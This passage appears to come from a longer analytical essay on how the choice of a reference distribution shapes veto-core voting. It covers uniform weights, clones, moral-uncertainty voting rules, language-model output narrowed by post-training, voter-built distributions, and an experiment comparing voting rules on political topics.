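Chooi and colleagues extend the neutrality argument to infinite spaces such as the interval from 0 to 1, where they say a neutral rule must use the uniform distribution. Equal weights on a finite list stay the same however we rename the alternatives, but renaming can change the weights on an interval. If we rename every number x as x², each alternative still has exactly one name, but the numbers from 0 to 0.5 become the numbers from 0 to 0.25, and the uniform distribution gives them a mass of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The uniform distribution is neutral only towards renamings that preserve length, so choosing it requires a decision that length is the right thing to preserve.

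The choice can change the outcome. Suppose a town has to set a speed limit between 30 and 60 km/h. Half of the voters want it as low as possible and the other half as high as possible, so the core is the limit that splits the mass of D in half. With equal weight on every speed, that is 45 km/h. But we can also describe a limit by how long it takes to drive a kilometre, which ranges from one minute at 60 km/h to two minutes at 30 km/h. With equal weight on every travel time, the core is a minute and a half, or 40 km/h, even though the voters' preferences are the same. The core moves because limits below 40 km/h have 1/3 of the mass when speeds are weighted equally and 1/2 when travel times are.

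In some problems, there is a good reason to prefer one scale. In *Policy Aggregation*, average reward is a weighted sum of time shares, so an extra hour of cleaning per week is worth the same to a given person whether the robot already cleans a little or a lot. This favors measuring policies by time. The speed limit has no natural scale, because residents may care about speed and drivers about travel time.

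### Splitting an option

Equal weight also depends on what counts as one alternative. Suppose that 55% of voters prefer a to b, and that a and b each have a mass of 0.5. Then a wins. If someone lists b in two versions that differ only by a comma, the mass of a falls to 1/3. Now a needs more than two-thirds of the votes, so one of the versions of b wins with 45%. With ten versions of b, a would need about 91%. Anyone who can add to the list can therefore gain power by submitting near-copies. Some voting rules that use no reference distribution are immune to exact copies.

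The robot example has the same problem. Suppose an engineer programs delivery as two actions, one by the stairs and one by the lift, and nobody cares which the robot uses. The policies now fill a triangle with corners for cleaning, the stairs and the lift. The policies with a cleaning share above x form a smaller triangle of the same shape, with (1 − x)² of the area. The core is at x = 0.37, where that fraction equals 0.4. The robot's cleaning time falls from 60% to 37% only because the engineer split delivery into two actions.

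In quantile shares, splitting a good into parts can change a bundle's rank. Suppose two heirs are dividing a clock and a box of four books, and each book is worth as much as the clock. If the executor lists the box as one lot, a random division gives an heir nothing, the clock, the box or both, with equal probability. The clock is at least as good as two of these four results, so its rank is 0.5. If the executor lists the books separately, there are 32 equally likely bundles, and the clock is at least as good as only six of them, so its rank is 0.19. Listing the books separately makes the same allocation look unfair rather than average, although the heir who gets the clock is no worse off.

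An organiser could make the versions of an alternative share a single weight. That solves the splitting problem, but the organiser then has to decide which alternatives are versions of the same thing, and equal weight was supposed to avoid such judgements.

### What "uniform" could mean for texts

If texts can be any length, there are infinitely many of them, and they cannot all have the same mass, because the total would be either zero or infinite instead of 1. So the organisers would have to set a maximum length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^286 texts of exactly 200 characters, and they make up about 96% of all texts up to that length. Raising the limit to 300 characters would move nearly all the mass to texts longer than 200 characters.

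Almost all of these texts are random letters, which would distort voters' power to block statements. A single voter could block a statement they thought worse than gibberish, because gibberish has nearly all the mass. But 99% of the voters could not block a statement they thought bad but better than gibberish, because all the readable texts they preferred would together have almost no mass.

The organisers could restrict the list to sensible statements, but positions that take more words would then have an advantage because they can be worded in more ways. A statement with ten places where two synonyms are interchangeable has 1,024 wordings, while one with three such places has eight. The organisers could give equal weight to positions instead of wordings, but then they would have to decide how many positions there are. If the list on the voting age is "lower it to 16" and "keep it at 18",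 each gets half of the weight. If it instead has separate entries for lowering the age to 16 for all elections, to 16 for local elections and to 17, then lowering the age gets three-quarters. Supporters of 18 could respond by asking for separate entries for 19, 20 and 21, which they would rank above any reduction.

Software can also turn a text into a list of numbers, and the organisers could then measure volume in the space of such lists, as in *Policy Aggregation*. But different programs assign different numbers, and much of the space would not correspond to anything a person would write. I know of no scale for statements that is as well justified as time shares are for policies.

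### Moral theories as voters

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats the problem as a vote among moral theories, each weighted by the person's credence in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be correct. Some theories only rank the available options and give no measure of how much better one is than another. For these, the book recommends the Borda rule, which voting theorists have long used for elections.

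MacAskill's short description of the rule, in the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, gives an option one point for each option that a theory ranks below it. The version in the book also subtracts a point for each option ranked above it, which can change the result only if there are ties. The option with the highest credence-weighted total wins. The rule therefore gives every option equal weight as a point of comparison.

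The book tests the rule on a runaway train that will kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train so that it kills one person, or push a large man into its path, which kills him but saves the five. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantian theory that ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal. She has the other 30% in a more sophisticated Kantian theory that ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last. Flicking the switch scores 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing −90, so under the rule Sophie should flick the switch.

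Now suppose the switch can go to the left or to the right, with the same effect. If these count as two options, doing nothing scores 60 and each way of flicking scores 50, so Sophie should let the five people die. MacAskill and colleagues call this bizarre. They propose using a measure, which gives each option a size so that all the sizes add up to 1. An option's score is then the total measure of the options ranked below it minus the total measure of the options ranked above it. If each of the three original options has a measure of 1/3, flicking to the left and flicking to the right can have 1/6 each, and flicking wins whether or not we split it. The rule can then also handle infinitely many options, because their measures can still have a finite sum.

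This measure has the same mathematical form as a reference distribution, and it raises the same question of who sets the sizes. The effect on Sophie's choice is considerable:

| Measure of doing nothing, flicking, pushing | Score of doing nothing | Score of flicking | Score of pushing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | −30 | flicking |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 15 | 12.5 | −40 | doing nothing |
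| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 15 | 30 | −22.5 | flicking |

Flicking's lead over doing nothing is 70 times the measure of pushing, minus 20, so flicking wins only if pushing has a measure above 2/7, or about 0.29. Whether Sophie should flick the switch therefore depends entirely on the measure of pushing, which none of her theories ranks first.

Tarsney objected in 2019 that no natural choice of measure seems to keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result. Tarsney restates the objection in *Vive la Différence?* and says it looks extremely difficult to define a measure in a principled and general way without implausible practical conclusions. In Sophie's case, for example, if the measure of an option reflected the number of ways to carry it out, a longer footbridge would give her more places to push from. That could raise the measure of pushing above 2/7 and oblige her to flick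 the switch.

*Moral Uncertainty* came out a year after the objection but does not answer it. MacAskill and colleagues say that the measure need not represent how likely the options are, and that their solution to splitting works whether or not the sizes are equal. Both points are correct, but Sophie still has no way to decide which measure to use.

The book does discuss which options the measure should cover, which bears on Tarsney's complaint. A broad version of the rule scores each option against every conceivable option, while a narrow version uses only those available in the current decision. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, because nobody could work out the total measure of all conceivable options above and below a given one. But the narrow version makes the result depend more on which options happen to be available. In one of their examples, a manager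 chooses between applicants X, Y and Z. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them X, Y, Z, 30% in one that ranks them Y, Z, X and 40% in one that ranks them Z, X, Y. Z wins, but if X withdraws, Y wins. Tarsney thinks that sensitivity to irrelevant options is a powerful objection to narrow rules but arguably harmless for broad ones, so the broad version may avoid his complaint, though nobody can calculate it.

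Rules that only compare options in pairs and count which of the two has more credence behind it need no measure. MacAskill and colleagues reject the main family of such rules because raising one's credence in a theory can make the outcome worse by that theory's standards. However, Tarsney pointed out to them that their own method can have the same fault when the person is also unsure about facts. They accept that this needs a solution and offer only a tentative one, so their method's advantage over pairwise rules is smaller than it first seems.

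The weights could instead depend on the votes. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, treats the Borda rule as one of a family of rules that compare each alternative with all the others. He criticises its equal weights for making it too sensitive to clones and to alternatives that everyone ranks below some other one, and proposes basing the weights on, for example, the voters' top choices. In Sophie's case, top-choice weights would be 0.6 for doing nothing, 0.4 for flicking and 0 for pushing. Doing nothing would win by 8 to −12, however many ways there were to flick the switch. This removes the dependence on irrelevant facts, but it also gives no weight to comparisons with pushing, and MacAskill and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it uses each theory's whole ranking.

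### Normalising theories by their variance

Some theories specify how much better one option is than another, but on scales we cannot compare. For these, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting. They rescale each theory's values to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), then choose the option with the highest credence-weighted total. They aim to give theories with equal credence equal influence on the choice.

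This method needs a measure too. In one of their examples, a theory gives options A, B, C and D the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and a second theory gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. With 39% credence in the first theory and 61% in the second, D beats A by 13.4 to 13.1. If D is listed as two identical options, the variances rise to 59.2 and 66.2. Rescaling to equalize the variances then shrinks the second theory's values more than the first's, and A wins. Giving each copy half of D's measure restores the original result. One of the book's two main arguments for using variance also starts from a finite list of equally weighted options.

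Lockhart proposed a method that needs no measure over options. It rescales each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same, and listing an option twice does not change that gap. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much power to theories that sort all options into two classes. They imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If we apply Lockhart's method across all possible decisions, a lie is as bad under the ban as that outcome is under utilitarianism, so even with 1% credence in the ban, this person must not lie to a murderer at the door to save their family.

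Tarsney doubts that a measure is enough to rescue variance voting. Even with one, some theories may have no defined variance, especially in the broad version. He also objects that how a theory ranks bad options affects how much its preferences among good options count. Suppose ten theories rank a million options without assigning them values, so Borda scores are used instead. All ten agree that the same 100 options are better than the rest. Nine also rank the other 999,900 in detail, while the tenth is indifferent among them. Because nearly all of the tenth theory's scores are equal, its variance is small, and rescaling magnifies its preferences among the good options.

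Tarsney somewhat overstates the problem in concluding that the tenth theory would get its favourite option even with 1% credence. With equal measure on every option, one step in the tenth theory's ranking of the good options counts about 58 times as much as a step in any other theory's ranking, for the same credence. At 1% credence, the tenth theory would still lose a close choice if the other nine agreed against it, but it would have about five times the influence of any one of them, only because it does not distinguish between options that nobody would choose. A measure that gave the bad options almost no weight would prevent this extra influence, but someone would first have to judge which options were bad.

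## The output of a language model as the yardstick

A language model gives strange and abusive texts little weight without anyone having to list them. Its sampling distribution could therefore serve as the reference distribution D. Chooi and colleagues suggest that it "might be a sufficiently neutral ground" in many cases.

The idea has advantages over equal weights. A model can produce practically any text, so nobody has to decide which statements to list. It puts most of its mass on readable statements rather than gibberish. A campaign cannot gain mass by submitting near-copies of its statement, because the model already exists. The algorithm only needs draws from D, and a model can write thousands of short statements with little compute. Neither side of the dispute writes the statements.

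Chooi and colleagues name two candidates, a base model and a model fine-tuned for the purpose. They lean towards base models partly because these seem more politically moderate than post-trained ones. An ordinary post-trained model with a suitable prompt would also work, and they use one in their experiments.

### What determines the sampling distribution

The developer chooses the training text, and positions common in that text will usually be common in a base model's output. Post-training then changes the output probabilities with far less data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

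The organisers choose the prompt. A base model only continues text, so they would have to write the opening of a document, and a citizens' assembly report will continue differently from a newspaper column. A post-trained model follows instructions, and a single word in them can matter. Chooi and colleagues ask in all their prompts for a "bridging" statement that aims to find common ground. In the 60/40 electorate described earlier, the compromise wins only if neither side's favourite has too much mass, so a prompt like this helps the compromise before anyone has voted.

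The program that picks each next word can alter the model's probabilities. For example, it can raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely words more likely, and one above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.

Many programs also discard unlikely words. With top-p set to 0.9, the program keeps the most likely words until their probabilities total at least 0.9 and ignores the rest. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes this setting as mild. But suppose the first word of a statement settles its position, and the possible first words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. The program keeps the first two, which total 0.95, and never picks the third. The third position then cannot win, though with a mass of 0.05 it could still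 have won a nearly unanimous vote.

Length limits and filters also affect the distribution. Chooi and colleagues ask for two to four sentences, which may leave no room for a position with several conditions. A filter shifts the probability of the texts it rejects to the remaining ones. If two sides each have probability 0.5, and a filter for offensive language removes a fifth of all statements, all from one side, that side's probability falls to 0.375.

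### Texts and positions

Voters care about positions, but a model assigns probabilities to exact texts. Any particular paragraph about the voting age has a tiny probability. The probability of the position "lower it to 16" is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of a text as a sum over meanings of the probability of each meaning times the probability of the wording given that meaning.

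Equal weights give more total weight to positions that people can word in more ways. Using a language model's output as the reference distribution helps with this problem. The wordings of a position share its probability, so having more of them does not by itself add any. A position with many wordings may still gain if people repeat it more often in the training text.

The settings can also make a position's mass depend again on how many ways it can be worded. Suppose that statements for lowering the voting age begin in one of three ways, each with a probability of 0.2, and statements against always begin in the same way, with a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, lowering the age has a mass of 0.60. At 0.5 it has 0.43, because the program squares each probability, and three squares of 0.2 add up to less than the square of 0.4. At 2 it has 0.68. Near 0, the program always picks the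 most likely opening, which is the one against, so lowering the age disappears even though it had most of the mass at 1.

Removing duplicates can have an even larger effect. If 40 of 100 draws are the identical sentence "Keep it at 18" and the other 60 are differently worded arguments for 16, removing the duplicates leaves 61 entries. The mass of keeping the age at 18 then falls from 0.40 to less than 0.02.

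### How post-training narrows the output

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the narrowing of model output to typicality bias, a preference for typical text among the people who rate responses for post-training. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

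They then work out what happens when a developer trains a model on such ratings. The usual method maximises the reward that the ratings imply, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If α is the strength of the bias and β the strength of the penalty, the best solution for responses of equal merit is

new probability ∝ (base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any bias makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose γ is 3 and three positions, each with a single wording, have masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the base model. Training changes these masses to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, even if the raters dislike none of the positions.

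Zhang and colleagues found that post-training greatly reduced how much one family of models' poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4% on this measure. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example responses, and to 10.8% after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a broader test on the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish the data and a copy of the model after each stage. Across 15 tasks, the two main post-trained versions, Think and Instruct, kept 34% and 38% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Think lost most of that diversity in the first stage, when it learned from the answers of only two other models. Instruct learned from more varied sources and lost more in later stages. Versions trained only by trial and error, with automatic rewards, kept 93%.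 How much diversity a model keeps therefore depends heavily on the developer's choice of data and method.

The losses were worst on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, where diversity matters most for voting. Think lost 78% of its diversity there. Vocabulary and phrasing often stayed varied or became more varied, so organisers who checked only that their statements were worded differently would miss the problem. However, the 78% comes from software that scores similarity of meaning and may not distinguish a statement from its opposite. In a second test, Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted each other, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real range of views or incoherence. Instruct's answers became more alike on both tests.

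Other comparisons also found less variety in the output of post-trained models than in that of base models. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten answers to each of 200 questions from two versions of the same model and grouped similar answers. The base version averaged 9.26 groups per question and the post-trained version 3.58, though the grouping relied on shared word pairs and so partly measured wording. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) examined what models write about climate change. Base versions covered the widest range of keywords, and large post-trained versions covered a narrower range than small ones.

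We know less about which views disappear. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training favoured majority or culturally dominant views. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a base model wrote in a left-leaning voice for some prompts and a right-leaning one for others, while its post-trained version described the issue as complex and listed perspectives. A reference distribution made from such output would put most of its probability mass on balanced overviews and little on any position someone might campaign for.

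Using several models may not help much. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that outputs were generally similar within and between models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that earlier claims of this kind lacked an adequate baseline, because answers to the same prompt will resemble each other whoever writes them. The objection is fair for comparisons between models, but it barely applies to comparisons of a model before and after post-training, where the base model is the baseline.

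### How far the loss can be undone

Raising the temperature, the obvious remedy, has only a weak effect on post-trained models. Yang and colleagues estimate that post-training cuts the number of plausible next words by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a response sometimes from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible words left, changing the sampling settings makes little difference. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers chat software puts around each message also make responses more alike, even at high temperatures.

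Organisers also can't simply tell the model what balance to strike. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 trials. For some targets, restoring the requested balance would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum available is 2. Telling the model to support each side equally often would probably fail in the same way.

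The same model could correctly describe the 70/30 split when asked for it in a single response. Zhang and colleagues use this ability in verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several responses (five, for example) with their probabilities. A narrowed model answers any request in the most typical way, so it always gives the same joke when asked for one about coffee. But a typical set of jokes with probabilities has to contain several different jokes. On the poetry task, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary request.

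Part of this gain may come just from asking for many responses at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, and sometimes worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. The method also gives organisers another setting to justify, because no probability limit is the natural one for a vote. They can ask for responses with a probability below 0.10 or below 0.01, and Zhang and colleagues found that lower limits give more varied output.

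Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone. Their main evidence is that switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore any diversity, but that is weak evidence about verbalized sampling. Springer and colleagues provide better evidence. They prompted for several different stories, or for ideas and then a story, which narrowed the gap to the base model but did not close it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) adds that post-training makes it harder to steer a model to other perspectives through its prompt.

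Changing the training works better. Springer and colleagues label documents with their topic and other features during the original training, then, during post-training, preserve how the model chooses labels. In one test, this closed about 85% of the gap. But only a developer that trains a model from the beginning can use this method.

Fine-tuning is more practical for organisers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys and measured how often two responses to the same question matched. Responses from three of the models initially matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those in the human data. With enough fine-tuning, the ratio came close to 1 for all four models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models fine-tuned to represent ten social groups always gave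 the same answer to a question in 25 cases, compared with 98 for models prompted with a description of the group.

Matching human diversity is not enough to make D acceptable. A distribution with masses of 0.7 and 0.3 on two positions is exactly as diverse as one with 0.3 and 0.7, but the share of votes each position needs is reversed. It is safer to compare the masses themselves. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 opinion questions, measuring the largest difference between the masses that two distributions give to the same set of answers. GPT-4o differed from the real survey results by 0.46 on average when it answered as 100 simulated respondents, and by 0.22 when it described the results directly. As shown earlier, a difference of 0.22 in D can change an alternative's critical epsilon by up to 0.22, which is more than the gap between a simple majority and a two-thirds requirement.

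Organisers could avoid post-training by using a base model. Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are off topic or of low quality, and in a veto-based method these outputs can deprive small groups of their veto. Suppose off-topic texts have a mass of 0.2 and every voter ranks them last. Any set that a group prefers to an on-topic statement then has a mass of at most 0.8, so no group with 20% of the voters or less can block that statement. Filtering out the off-topic texts restores the veto, but someone has to design the filter.

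Some of the diversity that post-training removes consists of mistakes, so losing it does no harm. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a study of computer code in which models trained on preferences produced a greater variety of working programs than base models, because more of their programs worked. But there is no test, like running a program, for whether an unusual view on immigration is a mistake.

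### What narrowing does to a group's veto

Suppose the same masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 belong to keeping the voting age at 18, lowering it to 16 for local elections and lowering it to 16 for all elections. If 55% of voters prefer both reductions to keeping the age at 18, they can block the status quo, because the reductions have a combined mass of 0.5 and it must only exceed 0.45. After post-training with γ at 3, raters' preference for familiar text cuts that mass to 0.22, so the 55% can no longer block the status quo, and more than 78% of voters would have to prefer the reductions to do so.

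Supporters of lowering the age for all elections also risk having their position left out of the sample, in which case nobody can choose it. In a sample of 20 statements, the position has a 99% chance of appearing at least once if its mass is 0.2, but only a 64% chance if its mass is 0.05.

In the extreme case, the model always writes the same statement, so that statement has all the probability mass. No coalition can block it, even if every voter ranks it last, because nothing they prefer has any mass. Its critical epsilon is 0, the best possible score. Organisers therefore can't use critical epsilon to find out whether D is too narrow, because the statements most likely under a narrow D look like common ground whether or not voters support them.

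### Four ways of generating the statements

Chooi and colleagues compare four ways of producing the 100 statements for each run of their experiment. In the first, the model sees only the topic. In the second, it answers as a different persona (a written description of a person) for each statement. In the third, it reads 100 statements written by personas and then writes new ones, which imitates a round of deliberation. In the fourth, it writes as a persona after reading what the other personas wrote.

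The two methods without personas use verbalized sampling and ask the model for responses with a probability below 0.10. The model reports a probability for each response, but every statement counts equally in D. Organisers of a real vote who copied this method would give equal weight to deliberately unusual statements, which is quite different from using the model's ordinary output.

Chooi and colleagues chose personas without the deliberation round for their main experiments. They say this gives "a more interesting distribution of alternatives", is fairly simple and fits their idea of basing D on the voters. It also made their graphs of the different voting rules easier to analyse. These are good reasons for an experiment that compares voting rules, but they don't show that personas give a fairer distribution. The critical epsilons can't show that either, because each method's epsilons are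 measured against its own 100 statements. A score of 0.01 may be easier to achieve among bland summaries than among statements that sharply disagree.

### Whether frequency should count

The main objection to all these versions is that how often a position appears in a model's output reflects who wrote the training text and how much they wrote, not how much weight the position deserves. The views of people who publish a lot online get more probability mass than the views of people who don't, and a view that everyone takes for granted may get little because nobody argues for it.

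Restoring a model's diversity does not answer this objection. An ordinary request to name a US state mostly produced California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to list states with probabilities, its average answer closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. That match is a success for the method, but in a vote on where to build a national museum, California would start with more probability than Wyoming only because people write about it more.

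A defender can accept all this and reply that D does not have to measure merit. Many accepted rules contain arbitrary numbers. Nobody can prove that a constitutional amendment should need two-thirds of the votes rather than 64%, but the requirement works because it is in place before the vote and both sides can tolerate it. By this standard, a model's output only has to be fixed in advance and tolerable to everyone.

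To fix the reference distribution in advance, the organisers would have to publish the exact model, prompt, settings and filters, and keep their own copy of the model, since a company can change or withdraw one that it hosts. They would also have to commit to a prompt before seeing its output. Otherwise, someone could try twenty reasonable prompts and keep the one that favours their side.

Getting people to accept the distribution is harder, because once it is published, each side can draw a few thousand statements and count how many it likes. A side that finds that the statements it likes have a total probability of only 0.05 has an obvious reason to object. People accept a two-thirds rule partly because it may block them on one issue and protect them on the next. They could accept a model for the same reason if a group with too little probability on the voting age had extra probability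 on immigration. If the same group has too little on every issue, it has no reason to agree.

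## A distribution built from the voters themselves

The n voters can supply the reference distribution D themselves, each contributing a mass of 1/n. A group with 30% of the voters then supplies 30% of D, however much its members publish online. Submitting near-copies doesn't add mass, because a voter who submits ten statements must divide the same 1/n among them. This gives each side less to object to than a model's output does, since a side that finds too little of its view there can blame whoever chose the model. Chooi and colleagues suggest a distribution of this kind as an alternative to a model's ordinary output, and they use one in their main experiment.

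### One proposal per voter

The oldest version is Mueller's procedure from 1978, in which voters take turns striking out proposals until one is left. The list contains one proposal from each of the n voters plus the status quo, so each entry has a mass of 1/(n + 1). The weights are equal again, but the voters wrote the list, so no organiser has to decide which alternatives belong on it. The status quo has a sixth of the total mass in a group of five and almost none in a city.

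The procedure gives voters a reason to consider others when they write proposals. A proposal cannot win if any voter ranks it last, so a plan to spend the whole budget on its author's street will fail if even one neighbour thinks it is the worst on the list.

This protection depends on all the proposals being different. Suppose that six of ten voters propose a, the other four propose b, and the status quo is a compromise, c, that everyone ranks second. The four who proposed b can strike only four of the six copies of a, while the other six strike every copy of b and then c. So a wins whatever the order of turns, even though four voters rank it last.

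### The majority counts twice

The same thing can happen under any distribution that voters supply, because a majority then counts twice, once in the votes and once in the mass. In a vote between two alternatives, D acts like a second electorate, here made up of the same people as the first. If a share p of the voters prefers a, and a has mass p under D, then a wins whenever 2p is more than 1, which is ordinary majority rule.

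In the 60/40 electorate, where 60% rank a first, 40% rank b first and everyone ranks the compromise c second, a distribution made of the voters' favourites has masses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on a, b and c. These are the first-place-vote weights discussed earlier, and they elect a. The majority's statements can differ. If 60 of 100 voters each write a different argument for a, and all 60 prefer each of those arguments to anything the other side wrote, they can block everything else.

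Minorities also count twice, as voters and as contributors to D, but this helps them less than it helps a majority. A group with a share t of the voters can force the winner to come from the statements it prefers only if those statements have a mass above 1 − t. The group can supply t itself, so more than 1 − 2t has to come from other voters, and only a majority can manage without them. A 30% group needs more than 0.40 from the other 70% of the voters, so it must like more than 57% of what they write. If the group contributed nothing to D, it would have to like more than 70%.

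Chooi and colleagues proposed the veto core to protect minorities. A distribution built from voters' favourite alternatives removes that protection whenever a majority agrees on what it wants, though someone who believes in majority rule will not mind this.

### A mixture of utilities

Double counting is worst when each voter gives their whole contribution to a single favourite. In another proposal from Chooi and colleagues, voters divide their contributions. A voter's utility for an alternative is a number measuring how much they value it, and each voter's utilities add up to 1. D gives each alternative its average utility over all voters. Drawing from D is the same as picking a voter at random, then picking an alternative with probability equal to that voter's utility for it.

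Suppose everyone in the 60/40 electorate gives 0.6 of their utility to their favourite and 0.4 to the compromise, c. The masses of a, b and c are then 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40, and c wins. If everyone gives 0.7 to their favourite and 0.3 to c, the mass of a is 0.42 and a wins. The compromise is the only winner as long as the majority gives less than two-thirds of its utility to a. The result here depends on whether people like the compromise almost as much as their favourite, which cannot be learned from rankings alone.

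Chooi and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 6.1. Suppose at least a share x + ε of the voters prefer everything in a set S to everything outside it. If S has more than 1 − x of the total utility, every member of the core at slack ε is in S. This follows because the mass of S is its share of the total utility, and a mass above 1 − x is enough for those voters to block every alternative outside S.

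Their Corollary 6.2 applies the theorem to a single alternative, but it gives the condition as more than x, which appears to be a misprint for 1 − x. The two conditions are the same at x = 1/2, the value Chooi and colleagues use to illustrate the result, but the printed version fails for smaller x. If 40% of voters rank a first and a has 0.45 of the total utility, while 60% rank b first and b has 0.55, the printed corollary implies both that a is the only member of the core and that b is. With 1 − x, it correctly implies only that b is.

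The mixture also protects popular alternatives. A coalition can block an alternative only if its share of the voters is larger than the alternative's mass, so a group with 20% of the voters or fewer cannot block an alternative with an average utility of 0.2.

The definition has a problem when there are infinitely many alternatives. Chooi and colleagues replace the sum of a voter's utilities with an integral, which needs a measure of its own, such as length. They introduce the mixture to handle their example of 99 voters who like only the number 0. But a single point has no length, so those voters' utilities would integrate to 0 instead of 1. Letting each voter name a distribution directly fixes this. The 99 voters then put all their mass on 0, which gets 0.99 of the total mass and wins.

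Near-copies on a finite list can change the winner if voters rate each entry separately. Suppose everyone in the 60/40 electorate rates their favourite at 9, the compromise at 3 and the remaining alternative at 0, and the organisers rescale each person's ratings to add up to 1. Each majority voter then gives 0.75 to their favourite, a, so a has a mass of 0.45, and a wins. If the list contains two versions of the compromise, both rated 3, each majority voter gives only 0.6 to a, its mass falls to 0.36, and one of the versions of the compromise wins. To avoid this, voters would have to divide a fixed number of points among positions instead of rating wordings, and someone would have to list the positions.

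### Statements written as random voters

Nobody can rate every statement a model could write, so in practice Chooi and colleagues draw the characteristics of a random voter and have a language model write a statement from that person's point of view. If people are more likely to write what they value more, this approximates the mixture of utilities without asking anyone for numerical ratings.

The personas come from a dataset that Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) describe in *PERSONA*. They took demographic details from individual records in a US census survey, generated personality scores from published probabilities, and picked core values and quirks from a list they compiled by hand. GPT-4 filled in the open-ended traits and rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. One persona is a 72-year-old widowed nurse, Catholic and Republican, who gardens and collects vintage medical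 equipment.

The prompt asks these personas for a "bridging statement" rather than their favourite position, and this can reverse the effect of double counting. Suppose that most people in the 60/40 electorate write the compromise, c, so that a, b and c have masses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The 40% can block a, because they prefer both b and c, which together have a mass of 0.9. The 60% can block b in the same way, because a and c also have a combined mass of 0.9. Neither group can block c, because the only alternative it prefers to c has a mass of 0.1. So c wins, whereas the same voters would elect a if the prompt asked for favourites.

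The result changes once more than a third of the majority write c instead of a. Organisers may therefore decide the winner by how they word the prompt, even though every statement comes from a voter's point of view. Asking for common ground is reasonable in an assembly whose members have agreed to look for it, but the 60% who would otherwise have won may not have agreed to that.

### The main experiment

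In the experiment mentioned earlier, Chooi and colleagues tested the method on six US political topics, using 815 adult personas from the dataset. They made ten runs per topic, each with 100 voters and 100 statements. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, wrote each statement in a run as a different persona and ranked the statements for every voter. D gave the 100 statements equal probability. Chooi and colleagues applied each voting rule to samples of only 20 voters and 20 statements, drawn four times per run, and then measured the critical epsilon of its choice against the full set of voters and statements.

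When the model voted by ranking all 100 statements at once, it often gave nearly the same ranking for very different personas, for example by copying the order in which the statements appeared. Chooi and colleagues therefore had it pick the ten best and ten worst, then the ten best and ten worst of the remainder, and so on. In a test with 100 voters, this produced 98 different rankings. But these rankings had a correlation of only 0.80 with those the model gave when it was allowed more reasoning, so the votes depended partly on that limit.

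The table gives the mean critical epsilon for three of the topics. Veto by consumption is the draining procedure described earlier, with equal weights. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the alternative that the fewest voters rank first.

| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
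| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0050 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 |

With 100 voters and 100 equally weighted statements, the critical epsilon can change only in steps of 0.01. On abortion, veto by consumption scored exactly 0 in 95% of the elections and Schulze in 75%. Plurality did so in 45%, less often than a random statement. Veto by consumption and Schulze differed by only 0.01 on average, or one voter in a hundred, though Schulze's bad cases were much worse than its average. Plurality probably did badly because it counts only first places, and with 20 statements, first places from a few voters can be enough to win.

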